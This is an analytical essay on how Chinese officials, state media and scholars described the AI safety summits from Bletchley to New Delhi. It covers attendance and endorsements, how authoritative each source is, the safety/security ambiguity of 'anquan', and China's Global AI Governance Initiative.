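# How Chinese officials, state media and scholars have read the AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

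## The four summits and the people who speak for China

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The Bletchley meeting dealt with the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Later hosts widened the agenda to include innovation, jobs, culture and access to AI for poorer countries.

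China took part in all four summits, and its officials, newspapers, research institutes and scientists have since given conflicting accounts of them. Some describe the summits as a place where Western governments write the rules, others as a useful channel for work on shared dangers, and others as a club that keeps China on the margins. How much weight an account deserves depends on what happened at that summit and who is speaking.

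### What China attended and what it endorsed

| Summit | Date | Host | Declared theme | Who represented China | Did China endorse the main text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | A government delegation, at the ministers' sessions only | No |
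| AI Action Summit, Paris | 6–11 February 2025 | France | Public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier and special representative of Xi Jinping | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Yes |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, includes China in its list of countries. Chinese state news agency Xinhua named China among the signatories of the Paris statement in *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, as Down To Earth noted in *AI Summit 2025* (2025). All three countries endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which is available on the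 website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

China signed neither of the two main texts from the Seoul summit, though some secondary accounts state that it signed the ministerial statement. On 21 May leaders met by video, and ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. On 22 May ministers met in person, and 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which covers, among other things, the thresholds at which an AI model becomes a severe risk. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes both texts and their signatories, and China is not among them. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' day. MLex, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul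 summit* (2024), reported on the afternoon of 22 May that China was present at the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements.

The mistaken belief that China signed the Seoul ministerial statement probably comes from reading the attendance list as a list of signatories. The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes twenty governments, all of which adopted the statement except China. Eight countries that are not on the list, among them Chile, Kenya and New Zealand, also adopted it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists participants and adopters separately and includes China only among the participants. The British list names institutions but not people, so it does not identify the head of the Chinese delegation.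 It includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

### Whose words count

Analysts of Chinese foreign policy have long graded Chinese statements by their source. *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) describes how Michael Swaine, an American political scientist, divides sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. A commentary written or approved by a committee outranks an article signed by a single scholar or party member. Swaine and his fellow analyst Alice Miller had US-China disputes in mind. *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* (88 Bar) warns that their lists are far from complete but considers the basic idea useful in other fields. For the AI summits, the scheme gives roughly the following order.

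The most authoritative statements are the speeches of Xi Jinping and of people who speak in his name. Zhang Guoqing went to Paris as Xi's special representative and a member of the Politburo, the small body that leads the Communist Party, so his speech there outranks anything a vice minister said at Bletchley or New Delhi. Lower officials repeat what these leaders say. In New Delhi, Chen Jiachang presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of principles for world AI governance, as Xi's own, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). But leaders' speeches are broad. Zhang said in Paris that China would work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements, as Xinhua reported in *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). That statement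 sets the official tone but is compatible with almost any private opinion of the summit.

Foreign ministry spokespersons give the government's position on the day they speak, and sometimes they say very little. *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025), the notice in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced Zhang's trip, is one sentence giving his titles, the dates and the fact that the host had invited him. The notice is good evidence of the rank Beijing gave the Paris summit, but no evidence of what Beijing expected to get there.

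The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the Chinese delegations to Bletchley and New Delhi. Its statements are the official Chinese account of what those delegations did, and they sometimes include facts that the host left out. For example, the day after the Bletchley summit closed, MOST announced that Wu Zhaohui had attended the senior ministers' meeting on the second day. The Japan Times (2023) noted that nobody had reported this before.

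Xinhua, the state news agency, and *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, carry the official account of events to the public. In February 2020 the US State Department put these two and three other outlets under the rules for foreign missions, as Ding recounts in *Telling Real News from Propaganda*. A Xinhua report of a minister's speech is close to a record of what the government wants people to know he said. The authority of commentary is harder to judge. *People's Daily* prints pieces on foreign affairs under the name Zhong Sheng (钟声), a pun on "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Swaine at first treated them as quasi-authoritative, but later ranked them at the upper end of non-authoritative sources. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still reads the column as an official diplomatic voice. A Zhong Sheng article on AI would therefore carry more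 authority than a professor's column but less than a ministry statement.

*Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid from the same publishing house as *People's Daily*, but its tone is much sharper. Its articles help show how far criticism of a summit may go in print, but they are a poor guide to policy because the paper can attack a meeting that Chinese diplomats are politely attending that same week.

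Below the media stand the state research institutes. Four of them matter here:

- CICIR, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security
- SIIS, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which belongs to the Shanghai city government
- CASS, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which answers to the State Council, China's cabinet
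- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry

Researchers at these institutes advise officials, and their articles are far longer than a spokesperson's remarks. The articles are often the best available evidence of the reasoning behind a position, but they are not proof that the government has adopted that reasoning.

University centres have more freedom but less standing, though their scholars sometimes do official work too. The main ones are the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Fudan researchers' survey of world AI governance, *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance", by Yao, Jiang and colleagues), came out in July 2026. Liang Zheng, the vice dean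 of I-AIIG, served as the Chinese expert in one of the New Delhi working groups and made recommendations on the summit's final documents. His colleague Wang Jingyu travelled with the delegation. Liang therefore has first-hand knowledge of the drafting in New Delhi, but on Seoul he would be commenting as an outside scholar. I-AIIG's report of their involvement credits MOST as its source, so even text on a university website may come from a ministry.

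Individual scientists speak for themselves. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), signed a declaration in London in 2026 on attacks that use AI, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Their signatures do not commit any ministry, but they are some evidence of the scientists' own views. Logogram argues in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that Chinese experts have considerable leeway where the top leadership has not yet settled on a view, and that what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think. The essay also acknowledges that a prominent expert may be a mouthpiece, or may talk about AI risk mainly to look far-sighted.

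### Several ministries, one delegation

The government at the top of this ranking may not have a single view. MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, gave a reason to think so within days of Bletchley, in *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*. It pointed out that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had released the Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before the summit, but that MOST represented the country there. MOST does not handle the auditing of algorithms or the testing and certification of models. MERICS described an emerging competition between Chinese bureaucracies over AI diplomacy, and counted it among the reasons why concrete cooperation might not follow. The bodies that would have had to do the testing had not necessarily agreed to the joint safety work that Wu Zhaohui spoke warmly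 about.

Later events support the claim that several bodies speak for China better than the claim that those bodies are rivals. Officials from both MOST and the foreign ministry went to New Delhi. At a UN meeting in New York in May 2026, Chen Jiachang of MOST spoke and China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was co-chair, according to Fudan CGAIG's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). By August the foreign ministry had its own coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who addressed a UN event in Xi'an (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026). All this could reflect rivalry or an ordinary division of labour.

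Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, gave a friendlier explanation in Paris when asked why China had no AI safety institute, the kind of government-backed body that tests advanced models in Britain and elsewhere. She said that several departments, institutions and companies were working on AI safety and that China had formed a network, later known in English as CnAISDA, so that all of them could take part (Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025)). On both her account and MERICS's, one delegation's words may not reflect the whole government's view.

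### The word *anquan*

The usual Chinese name for the Bletchley meeting is 人工智能安全峰会. The middle word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" (the absence of accidents and harm) and "security" (protection from attack or threat). English speakers took an "AI safety summit" to be about models that might go wrong or help someone build a weapon, but the Chinese title can equally mean a summit about the security of states.

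Chinese texts use *anquan* (安全) to mean both "safety" and "security", sometimes within a few lines. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, reproduced in *Contribution by China* (2025), asks countries to hold to a common *anquanguan* (安全观, "security concept") and to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, which the English version translates as "security". *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), Tsinghua AIR's account of the London meeting, uses *anquan* for "safety" in the name of the scientists' forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and for "security" in *guojia anquan* (国家安全, "national security").

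Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", a Chinese translation can hide changes in the English wording. The Seoul ministers wrote of "AI safety and security", while the New Delhi Declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" and does not contain the word "safety". A Chinese version that used *anquan* in both documents would not show that "safety" had been dropped. A Chinese official who calls for cooperation on *anquan* may be thinking of dangerous models, foreign threats to the state, or both, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding sentences.

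### Three readings of the summits

Most Chinese comment on the summits fits one of three readings, or mixes them. The **rule-setting reading** is that Western governments use the summits to write AI rules and standards for everyone. The **cooperation reading** is that the summits are a useful place to work with other countries on the risks of frontier AI. The **exclusive-club reading** is that the summits admit some countries fully and keep others, including China, at the edge or outside.

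The rule-setting and exclusive-club readings are both complaints about the West, and writers move easily from one to the other. The rule-setting reading is about who writes the text, while the exclusive-club reading is about who is invited. A country can attend a meeting where others finished the draft a month earlier, or be excluded from one that produces no rules.

Bletchley and Seoul show the difference between objecting to an exclusive club and objecting to a statement. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants of the second day, and China was missing from the group photograph. A Chinese writer who complains about that is objecting to the club. In Seoul, China took no part in the leaders' session, which also fits the exclusive-club reading. It attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not adopt their statement,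 which has to do with what the text said or who had written it.

The two complaints also have different remedies. An invitation answers the exclusive-club complaint, but only a share in the drafting, or a move to a body such as the UN, could answer the rule-setting complaint. Liang Zheng's part in the New Delhi documents is therefore stronger evidence against the rule-setting reading than Chen Jiachang's attendance.

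Two stock phrases help identify the readings in Chinese. "Small circle" (小圈子), the usual official term for a closed group of like-minded states, normally belongs to the exclusive-club reading. "Bloc formation" (阵营化), the splitting of AI governance into rival camps, can go with either complaint. The same speaker can hold more than one reading. At Bletchley the Chinese delegation called for cooperation on AI safety and, in the same appeal, for a larger role for developing countries in governing AI (Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*). The first call belongs to the cooperation reading, while the second implies that too few countries are making the rules.

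### Limits of the evidence

Censorship limits what anyone in China can publish about a summit, though the limits vary. Where the leadership has taken a position, published agreement is weak evidence that the writer agrees in private, and a lack of published criticism is even weaker evidence. Logogram notes that experts who know the system usually keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines.

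When India invited China to the New Delhi summit, Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) relied on analysts, among them Lin Minwang of Fudan, to interpret the invitation. The opinion may well be Lin's own, but the newspaper chose to ask him and chose which of his sentences to print. Some coordination may also come before the interview. A witness from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States (FPRI, 2011) testified that propaganda officials could set the priorities of news coverage and coordinate with the policy experts who often talk to foreign journalists. That testimony is old and concerned security policy, so it is a reason for caution about the AI commentary but does not prove that the commentary was coordinated.

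The same witness said that these officials craft different narratives for domestic and foreign audiences, so English editions are a doubtful substitute for the Chinese. Even a university page can differ in emphasis between the two languages. The Chinese account of Fu Ying's appearance in Paris begins with the dates of the summit and the name of the forum. The English one, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), begins with the message that the governance of AI safety should rise above geopolitical interference and that China is willing to work with the world. Speeches that scientists give in Chinese, to Chinese audiences and with no English publicity, are better evidence of what the speakers believe, because foreigners were unlikely to hear them.

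## What Chinese institutions wanted from AI rules before Bletchley

China had stated most of what it wanted from international AI rules before the first AI summit met. On 18 July 2023 James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and told the council that Britain planned a summit of world leaders on AI safety that autumn. Later in the meeting, according to the UN record, China's ambassador Zhang Jun supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He also asked for AI systems to be tested throughout their life cycle, so that people could press a "pause button" at critical moments. He accused certain developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct the technological development of others.

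Zhang did not mention the British summit, but his speech already contained the ideas behind all three readings of it. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who briefed the council that day, went further on the dangers, saying AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the spokesperson grouped the Initiative's contents under development, security and governance. The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has no such headings. It consists of a preamble and eleven proposals, of which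 roughly the first four concern development, the next three the security and fairness of AI systems, and the last four governance.

The development proposals begin with general aims, such as putting people first and using AI against climate change. Under these proposals, all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China therefore opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese phrase for sanctions and export controls.

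The clause on exclusive groups condemns only groups that hold back other countries' AI. Leaving some countries out of a meeting does not obviously do that. To use the clause against a safety summit, a critic would have to argue that the summit's rules would also slow AI development in the countries outside it.

The Chinese text is sharper than the English. It accuses such groups of obstructing others "maliciously" (恶意), a word missing from the English version. Another proposal, on respect for sovereignty, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The Chinese version refers to using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes, which points at the leading AI powers, while the English mentions only "AI technologies".

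On security, China asks for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems. It also wants developers to make their models easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". These requests are close to what a summit on frontier AI might discuss, and a Chinese official who wanted to cooperate at Bletchley could quote them without departing from Xi's position. The proposal does not specify who would do the testing, or whether one country would accept another's results.

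China wanted developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in AI governance, with equal rights, opportunities and rules for all. It also wanted decisions by consensus and full respect for differences between national policies, which together would have made it hard to adopt a rule that a large state opposed.

The last proposal supports discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This committed China only to discussing such an institution, not to creating or obeying one. But the wording shows that China preferred to have rules made at the UN, and any summit called by a single government would not meet that preference.

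The Initiative does not mention the British summit, and its timing is weak evidence that China wrote it as a reply. Much of the wording was older. Zhang had used several of the same ideas in July, and he cited a Chinese security paper from February that already called for governance standards based on broad consensus. China quickly put the document to use. Its UN mission sent the text to the Secretary-General on 23 October, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), and Wu Zhaohui's delegation repeated the Initiative's appeal for developing countries at Bletchley, Xinhua reported.

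### The Shanghai report on international rules

Diplomatic texts rarely name the countries they complain about, but researchers at the Shanghai institute SIIS were freer to do so. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest over AI rules and names Britain's summit as part of it. The lead author, Lu Chuanying, ran SIIS's research centre on cyberspace governance and also had a post at Tsinghua's CISS.

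SIIS dated the report October 2023. Tsinghua CISS, one of two university centres that issued it jointly with SIIS, announced it on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The text is probably older, because the latest events in it are from July and it never mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative. The authors treat Zhang's July speech as a full statement of China's values on AI governance, which may be why the report and the Initiative resemble each other. According to a notice in the English edition, the views are the authors' own.

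Lu and colleagues sort the countries and bodies in the contest into three levels:

- The UN is trying to lead. Its Secretary-General had backed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the authors think this could become the basic structure for later rules.
- Developed countries are trying to monopolise the leading role. The United States works through different partners for different purposes: NATO and AUKUS (its pact with Australia and Britain) for defence, the Quad (its group with Australia, India and Japan) and a trade council with the EU for standards, and the Summit for Democracy for values.
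- Developing countries are weak, partly because their AI industries are behind and partly because they have shown little interest in the rules.

Britain appears with the Netherlands at the second level, in what the English edition calls an "alliance of consensus". The Chinese original, 观念一致同盟, is closer to "alliance of the like-minded". The Independent reported that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had used the word "like-minded" for the countries he would invite.

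The authors grant that the coming summit might seem to help international rule-making, but they write that Sunak had inadvertently revealed Britain's "true intention", which was to coordinate with the United States and consolidate the two countries' joint leadership in future technology. They add that Britain was also trying to set up an international AI regulator in London and so control the international discourse on AI rules.

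This strong claim rests on thin evidence, namely one remark by Sunak and London's ambition to host an agency. The authors do not examine the summit's agenda. The English and Chinese editions also quote the summit's stated purpose differently. In the English edition it is to coordinate "AI safety standards and policies", while in the Chinese edition it is a common approach to the risks of AI, with no mention of standards.

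An outside account supports part of the suspicion. The London defence think tank RUSI, in *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, described the summit as one way for Britain to counter the impression that it was a bystander in setting AI standards. RUSI's reason was that the United States and the EU were already working on a code of conduct in a council that Britain did not belong to. On that view, Britain was worried about being left out, which fits badly with the picture of a united Western bloc.

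### Domains, values and a path for China

Lu and colleagues list five domains that international AI rules cover: ethics, international security (mainly military and nuclear uses), technical safety, technological innovation and social development. Of these, Britain's agenda covered only technical safety and perhaps some of international security. A reader who accepts the whole list would find a summit on frontier risk too narrow, however well it went.

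The authors take technical safety seriously, so their distrust of the British summit cannot come from a belief that AI is harmless. Like Western safety researchers, they ask for supervision that still works as systems become more capable, methods for understanding how a model reaches its decisions, and tests for dangerous capabilities. They also cite, without dismissing it, the 2023 statement in which researchers and business leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

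They describe three values as Chinese. The first is the safe and orderly development of technology, and they insist that domestic rules must not sacrifice industrial progress. The second is "responsible artificial intelligence", which includes fairness, privacy and clear accountability. The third is open exchange and collaboration across countries and types of institution. Little in this list is unique to China. "Responsible AI" was also in the title of the Dutch summit on military AI that they criticise. The distinctive part is that development comes first and governance exists to serve it.

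The recommended path for China has the UN at its centre. Lu and colleagues want China to

- write rules through the UN, including a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026
- gather the positions of developing countries and combine them with its own
- promote AI industries in the Global South, especially in Southeast Asia and the Middle East
- set up dialogues on AI safety and stability with other major powers
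- encourage Chinese technology companies to take part in international talks.

The fourth item is surprising given the attack on London, because Britain is one of the countries with which the authors want a dialogue. Their view of the Dutch summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, is just as mixed. They first present it as an example of a Western agenda, because the hosts did not invite Russia, but later as an encouraging precedent, because more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement there. The authors evidently thought that China might gain from attending a summit even if a Western government had called it for selfish reasons.

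### Rule-making power and discourse power

The argument relies heavily on two terms that Lu and colleagues don't define. The first is *zhudaoquan* (主导权), literally "the power to lead", which in rule-making means being able to decide which rules get written and who writes them. Lu and colleagues describe how a few countries could acquire this power by first reaching agreement inside a small circle that they lead, then promoting that agreement to everyone else as international rules. Developing countries would end up accepting standards they had no part in drafting.

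The Chinese original uses the same word, *zhudaoquan*, for what the West is trying to monopolise and for what China should strive to obtain. The English edition translates it as "dominance" in the first case and "initiative" in the second, so English readers could easily conclude that the text opposes any country leading the process. The Chinese text opposes a Western monopoly and wants China to lead too, with the UN as the main stage.

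The second term is *huayuquan* (话语权), "discourse power". The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *discursive power* defines it as the ability to shape the ideas, frames and sources of authority that guide political decisions. The concept responded to Chinese nationalists' frustration that their country had grown richer and stronger without gaining matching influence over world affairs. Xi told the Politburo in 2021 that China needed international discourse power to match its national strength, according to the China Media Project's *discourse power*.

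Chinese leaders and scholars had linked discourse power to rules well before the AI summits. CCP Watch (2018) quotes Xi calling for faster promotion of China's "global discourse power and rule-making in cyberspace". Wang (2019), in *Power of discourse in free trade agreement negotiation*, explains this power in terms of a country's abilities to control, assimilate and contest rules.

The proposed London regulator illustrates the difference between discourse power (*huayuquan*) and rule-making power. If it published a definition of a dangerous AI model, the definition would bind nobody, but governments without their own experts might adopt it, and later negotiators might start from it. Britain would then have discourse power. It would have rule-making power if it and its partners could also decide which treaty or standard came out of those negotiations. Lu and colleagues do not distinguish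 the two when they write that Britain wants an agency in London in order to hold *huayuquan* over the making of AI rules.

English translation also obscures the term in the SIIS paper, which says developing countries lack *huayuquan* in the Chinese edition and "voice" in the English one. The Initiative also has "voice" in English, but its Chinese word is *fayanquan* (发言权), the right to speak. The two words differ in meaning, since a country can have the right to speak at a meeting and still have no influence on the terms of the debate.

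### What each reading predicts about a summit called by London

The rule-setting reading assumes that whoever convenes the first talks also sets their terms. An observer who holds this view is likely to ask who drafted the summit's text and whether a permanent body will follow, and to contrast London with the UN. Such an observer will see talk of safety as a pretext. An invitation to the summit should not soften the criticism unless it comes with a share in the drafting.

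Commentators who take the cooperation reading start from risks that cross borders. They are likely to discuss specific dangers, testing and human control, welcome China's presence, and ask for the work to continue. They may still prefer the UN in the long run and see the summit as a useful supplement. They will probably care less about the host's motives than about whether the countries that build the most advanced models attend.

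Observers who see the summits as an exclusive club will probably focus on the guest list, the level of China's invitation and any sessions closed to China. They may also object that too few developing countries are present. Their complaints should be strongest while China's participation is uncertain, and should continue if China is invited to only part of a summit.

A call for a larger role for developing countries reveals little, because it follows from both complaints about the West and was official policy anyway. Statements made before and after a change in China's treatment are more useful, and its treatment changed in the weeks before Bletchley. On 18 September 2023 *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, warned that a "US-led club" seemed set to impose its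 own rules through the summit. It asked for China to be invited as a full participant. The next day Cleverly announced that Britain had invited China, saying it could not protect the public from AI's risks while excluding a leading AI nation (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). If the newspaper meant what it wrote, full participation at Bletchley should have satisfied it. Lu and colleagues never raised the question of an invitation, so they would have had no reason to change their minds.

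## Bletchley, November 2023: one summit described in three ways

Chinese officials described the Bletchley summit in friendly terms, but they mostly reused sentences the government had written before the summit. Newspapers and scholars judged it more freely, with views ranging from praise for a new common model to complaints about a club of American allies.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech and the Xinhua report

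Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, kept close to the Global AI Governance Initiative in his speech at the opening session on 1 November 2023. He said that countries of any size had equal rights to develop and use AI and asked for AI technology to be open source, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters from the official translation. His most specific requests, reported in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), also from Reuters, were for a system of tests based on each AI system's risk and for AI that "always remains under human control".

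Wu also made "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development. The phrase in the Initiative's Chinese text is *shehui anquan* (社会安全), which here means the safety or security of society, not pensions. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the official translation uses "security".

Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, thought parts of the speech were about the United States. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), he read the line on equal rights as an allusion to American limits on chip exports, which Washington had tightened on 17 October. He read the line on open source as a defence of a practice that benefits China and that some people in the West were starting to abandon. His reading is plausible, but both points were already in the Initiative. Wu was repeating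 a standing complaint, so his words are poor evidence of what he thought of the summit itself.

The same caution applies to the Xinhua report of 1 November. In it the delegation calls the summit "an important platform for dialogue" and an opportunity for cooperation on AI safety. This is the official version of the cooperation reading, and the only sentence in the report that judges the summit. Much of the rest comes from the Initiative's preamble. In the English translation of the preamble that China's Ministry of Commerce reposted from the internet regulator's website, AI governance "bears on the future of humanity" and is a common task for all countries. In the Xinhua report, the delegation says it "has a bearing on the fate of all of humanity" and is a task for countries around the globe. The report then repeats the points in the preamble's next sentence in nearly the same order: shared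 security, equal weight for development and security, and consensus through dialogue. Xinhua's English is closer to the Chinese original than the government's own translation is, so the reporter probably worked from a Chinese text.

Xinhua left out the testing system and human control, although Wu had asked for both that day and both were official policy. It reported only that countries should "strengthen technology risk management and control". It also didn't mention the Bletchley Declaration. Britain published the Declaration the same day, so haste may explain that omission, but it explains the gaps in the account of Wu's speech less well. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that attended the summit, did include human control when it summarised the speech in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*.

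A second Xinhua piece moved even further from Britain's agenda. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times reprinted it as *World Insights* (2023), with a headline about "ethics, sovereignty concerns". Sovereignty is a theme of the Initiative, but the word does not appear in the Declaration.

### The ambassador's article and the foreign ministry

Zheng Zeguang, China's ambassador in London, wrote about the summit for The Times on 11 November. *We will work with global community on AI* (Zheng, 2023) briefly describes it as an event where leading players, including China, set out their positions. The article then discusses China's AI industry of 4,300 companies and summarises the Initiative.

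Zheng did not mention the Declaration his government had endorsed, or any closed session. His summary includes China's opposition to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, but he did not apply the phrase to his British hosts. He ended with an offer to work with the international community, "including the UK". The article therefore fits the cooperation reading, but Zheng did not assess whether the summit had been useful.

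Zheng called China "an advanced AI power". Ten days earlier CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, had introduced the delegation with the words "As a developing country" in *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023). Xing (2023) reports in *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* that Chinese television had also expected Wu to reflect the concerns of the Global South. China can reasonably claim to be both an advanced power and a developing country. The first description supports its place in any serious discussion of frontier AI, and the second lets it speak for countries that Britain did not invite.

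No foreign ministry briefing on the summit has been found. The ministry held a regular press conference on the day the summit opened, and a reporter may have asked about the summit then or later that week. The nearest ministry statement, a commentary on the Initiative dated 18 October, came too early to assess Bletchley. Zheng's article is therefore the closest thing to a foreign ministry view of the summit.

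An association under the ministry's direction did hold a briefing for Chinese and foreign journalists on 24 November, but it was about the Initiative. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* includes a transcript of the television coverage. The speakers came from the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, neither of which had led the delegation to Bletchley. Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration criticised the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together. He was making access to technology a condition of cooperation on governance. Wu had also asked for equal rights, but the accounts of his speech contain no such condition.

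### A common model and a "small circle"

*Global Times* printed both praise and complaint, sometimes in the same article. The day before the summit, its article *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) presented the invitation as proof that nobody could govern AI without China. Observers cited there doubted that the meeting would achieve much, because its agenda was "tinted with exclusiveness".

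Global Times followed with its main English report, *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), on the evening of 2 November. In it, Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, argued that the Declaration had established the future model for dealing with AI risks. He expected people to look back on the Declaration as the origin of AI governance. This is the most generous version of the cooperation reading, since the Declaration is not binding and specifies little of what governments must do.

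Li also said that China could speak for the Global South and offer an alternative to Western regulation. He described the EU as regulating risks in advance, and China as letting companies sell AI products first and adding rules when it needs them. He evidently thought a common model left room for competition over whose rules other countries would copy.

At the end of the same article, Qin An, deputy director of an expert committee on counter-terrorism and cyber security at the China Society of Police Law, responded to Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister. Dowden had told Bloomberg that "like-minded countries" would hold some sessions that it might not be appropriate for China to join. Qin said these countries were following an American strategy of forming a "small circle" of core allies against China. *Global Times* itself added that Western countries were hypocritical to seek China's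 help on some matters while trying to isolate it on others.

### Who was in the room on the second day

The quarrel over closed sessions grew out of a British dispute over China's invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published before the summit, described how Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation and work with allies instead. Dowden's remark suggested a compromise in which China would attend the opening but not everything that followed.

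Qin made his complaint one day before the Ministry of Science and Technology announced that Wu had attended the senior ministers' meeting on the second day. Hall and Ray (2023), in the Atlantic Council commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, also place Wu at closed government meetings that day. But Britain did not count China among the day's "like-minded" participants. These accounts are consistent if the second day had one meeting for like-minded countries and another that included China, but none of the Chinese commentators gave this explanation.

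The complaint continued after the ministry announced that Wu had attended the second day. More than two weeks later, on 20 November, Liang Xiao (2023) wrote in *Rules or barriers?*, a column in the English-language state weekly *Beijing Review*, that Britain had invited China only to the first day. Liang may have missed the news or thought the original terms of the invitation more important. Either way, the column gives readers the false impression that China left early.

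The strongest evidence for Qin's complaint was a plan for frontier safety testing that neither he nor the columnist mentioned. The British government told the UK Parliament that participants had agreed on this plan as well as the Declaration. Countries promised to develop state-led evaluation, and companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models, which was more practical than anything in the Declaration. If the like-minded group settled the plan without China, the closed sessions kept China out of decisions about testing, even though Wu had asked for a testing system in his speech the day before.

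*China Daily*'s coverage gives limited evidence on whether Britain's treatment of China mattered to Chinese newspapers. Its September editorial had warned of a US-led club and asked for China's full participation. After the opening session, *Countries pledge AI safety cooperation at UK summit* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reported the Declaration, Wu's speech and Sunak's praise without any complaint about access. This would fit with the invitation having satisfied the newspaper, but the article was a news report, and reporters often leave out complaints that an editorial writer would make.

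### Who makes the rules

Liang Xiao's column in *Beijing Review* mainly fits the rule-setting reading. Liang called the summit and the Declaration "landmarks" but asked who should make the rules for a world with AI. Liang feared that countries and companies leading in AI would write rules to keep their lead, denying the Global South a level playing field. Liang also thought it quite possible that Western governments would aim future AI rules at China, as they had done with export controls on chips.

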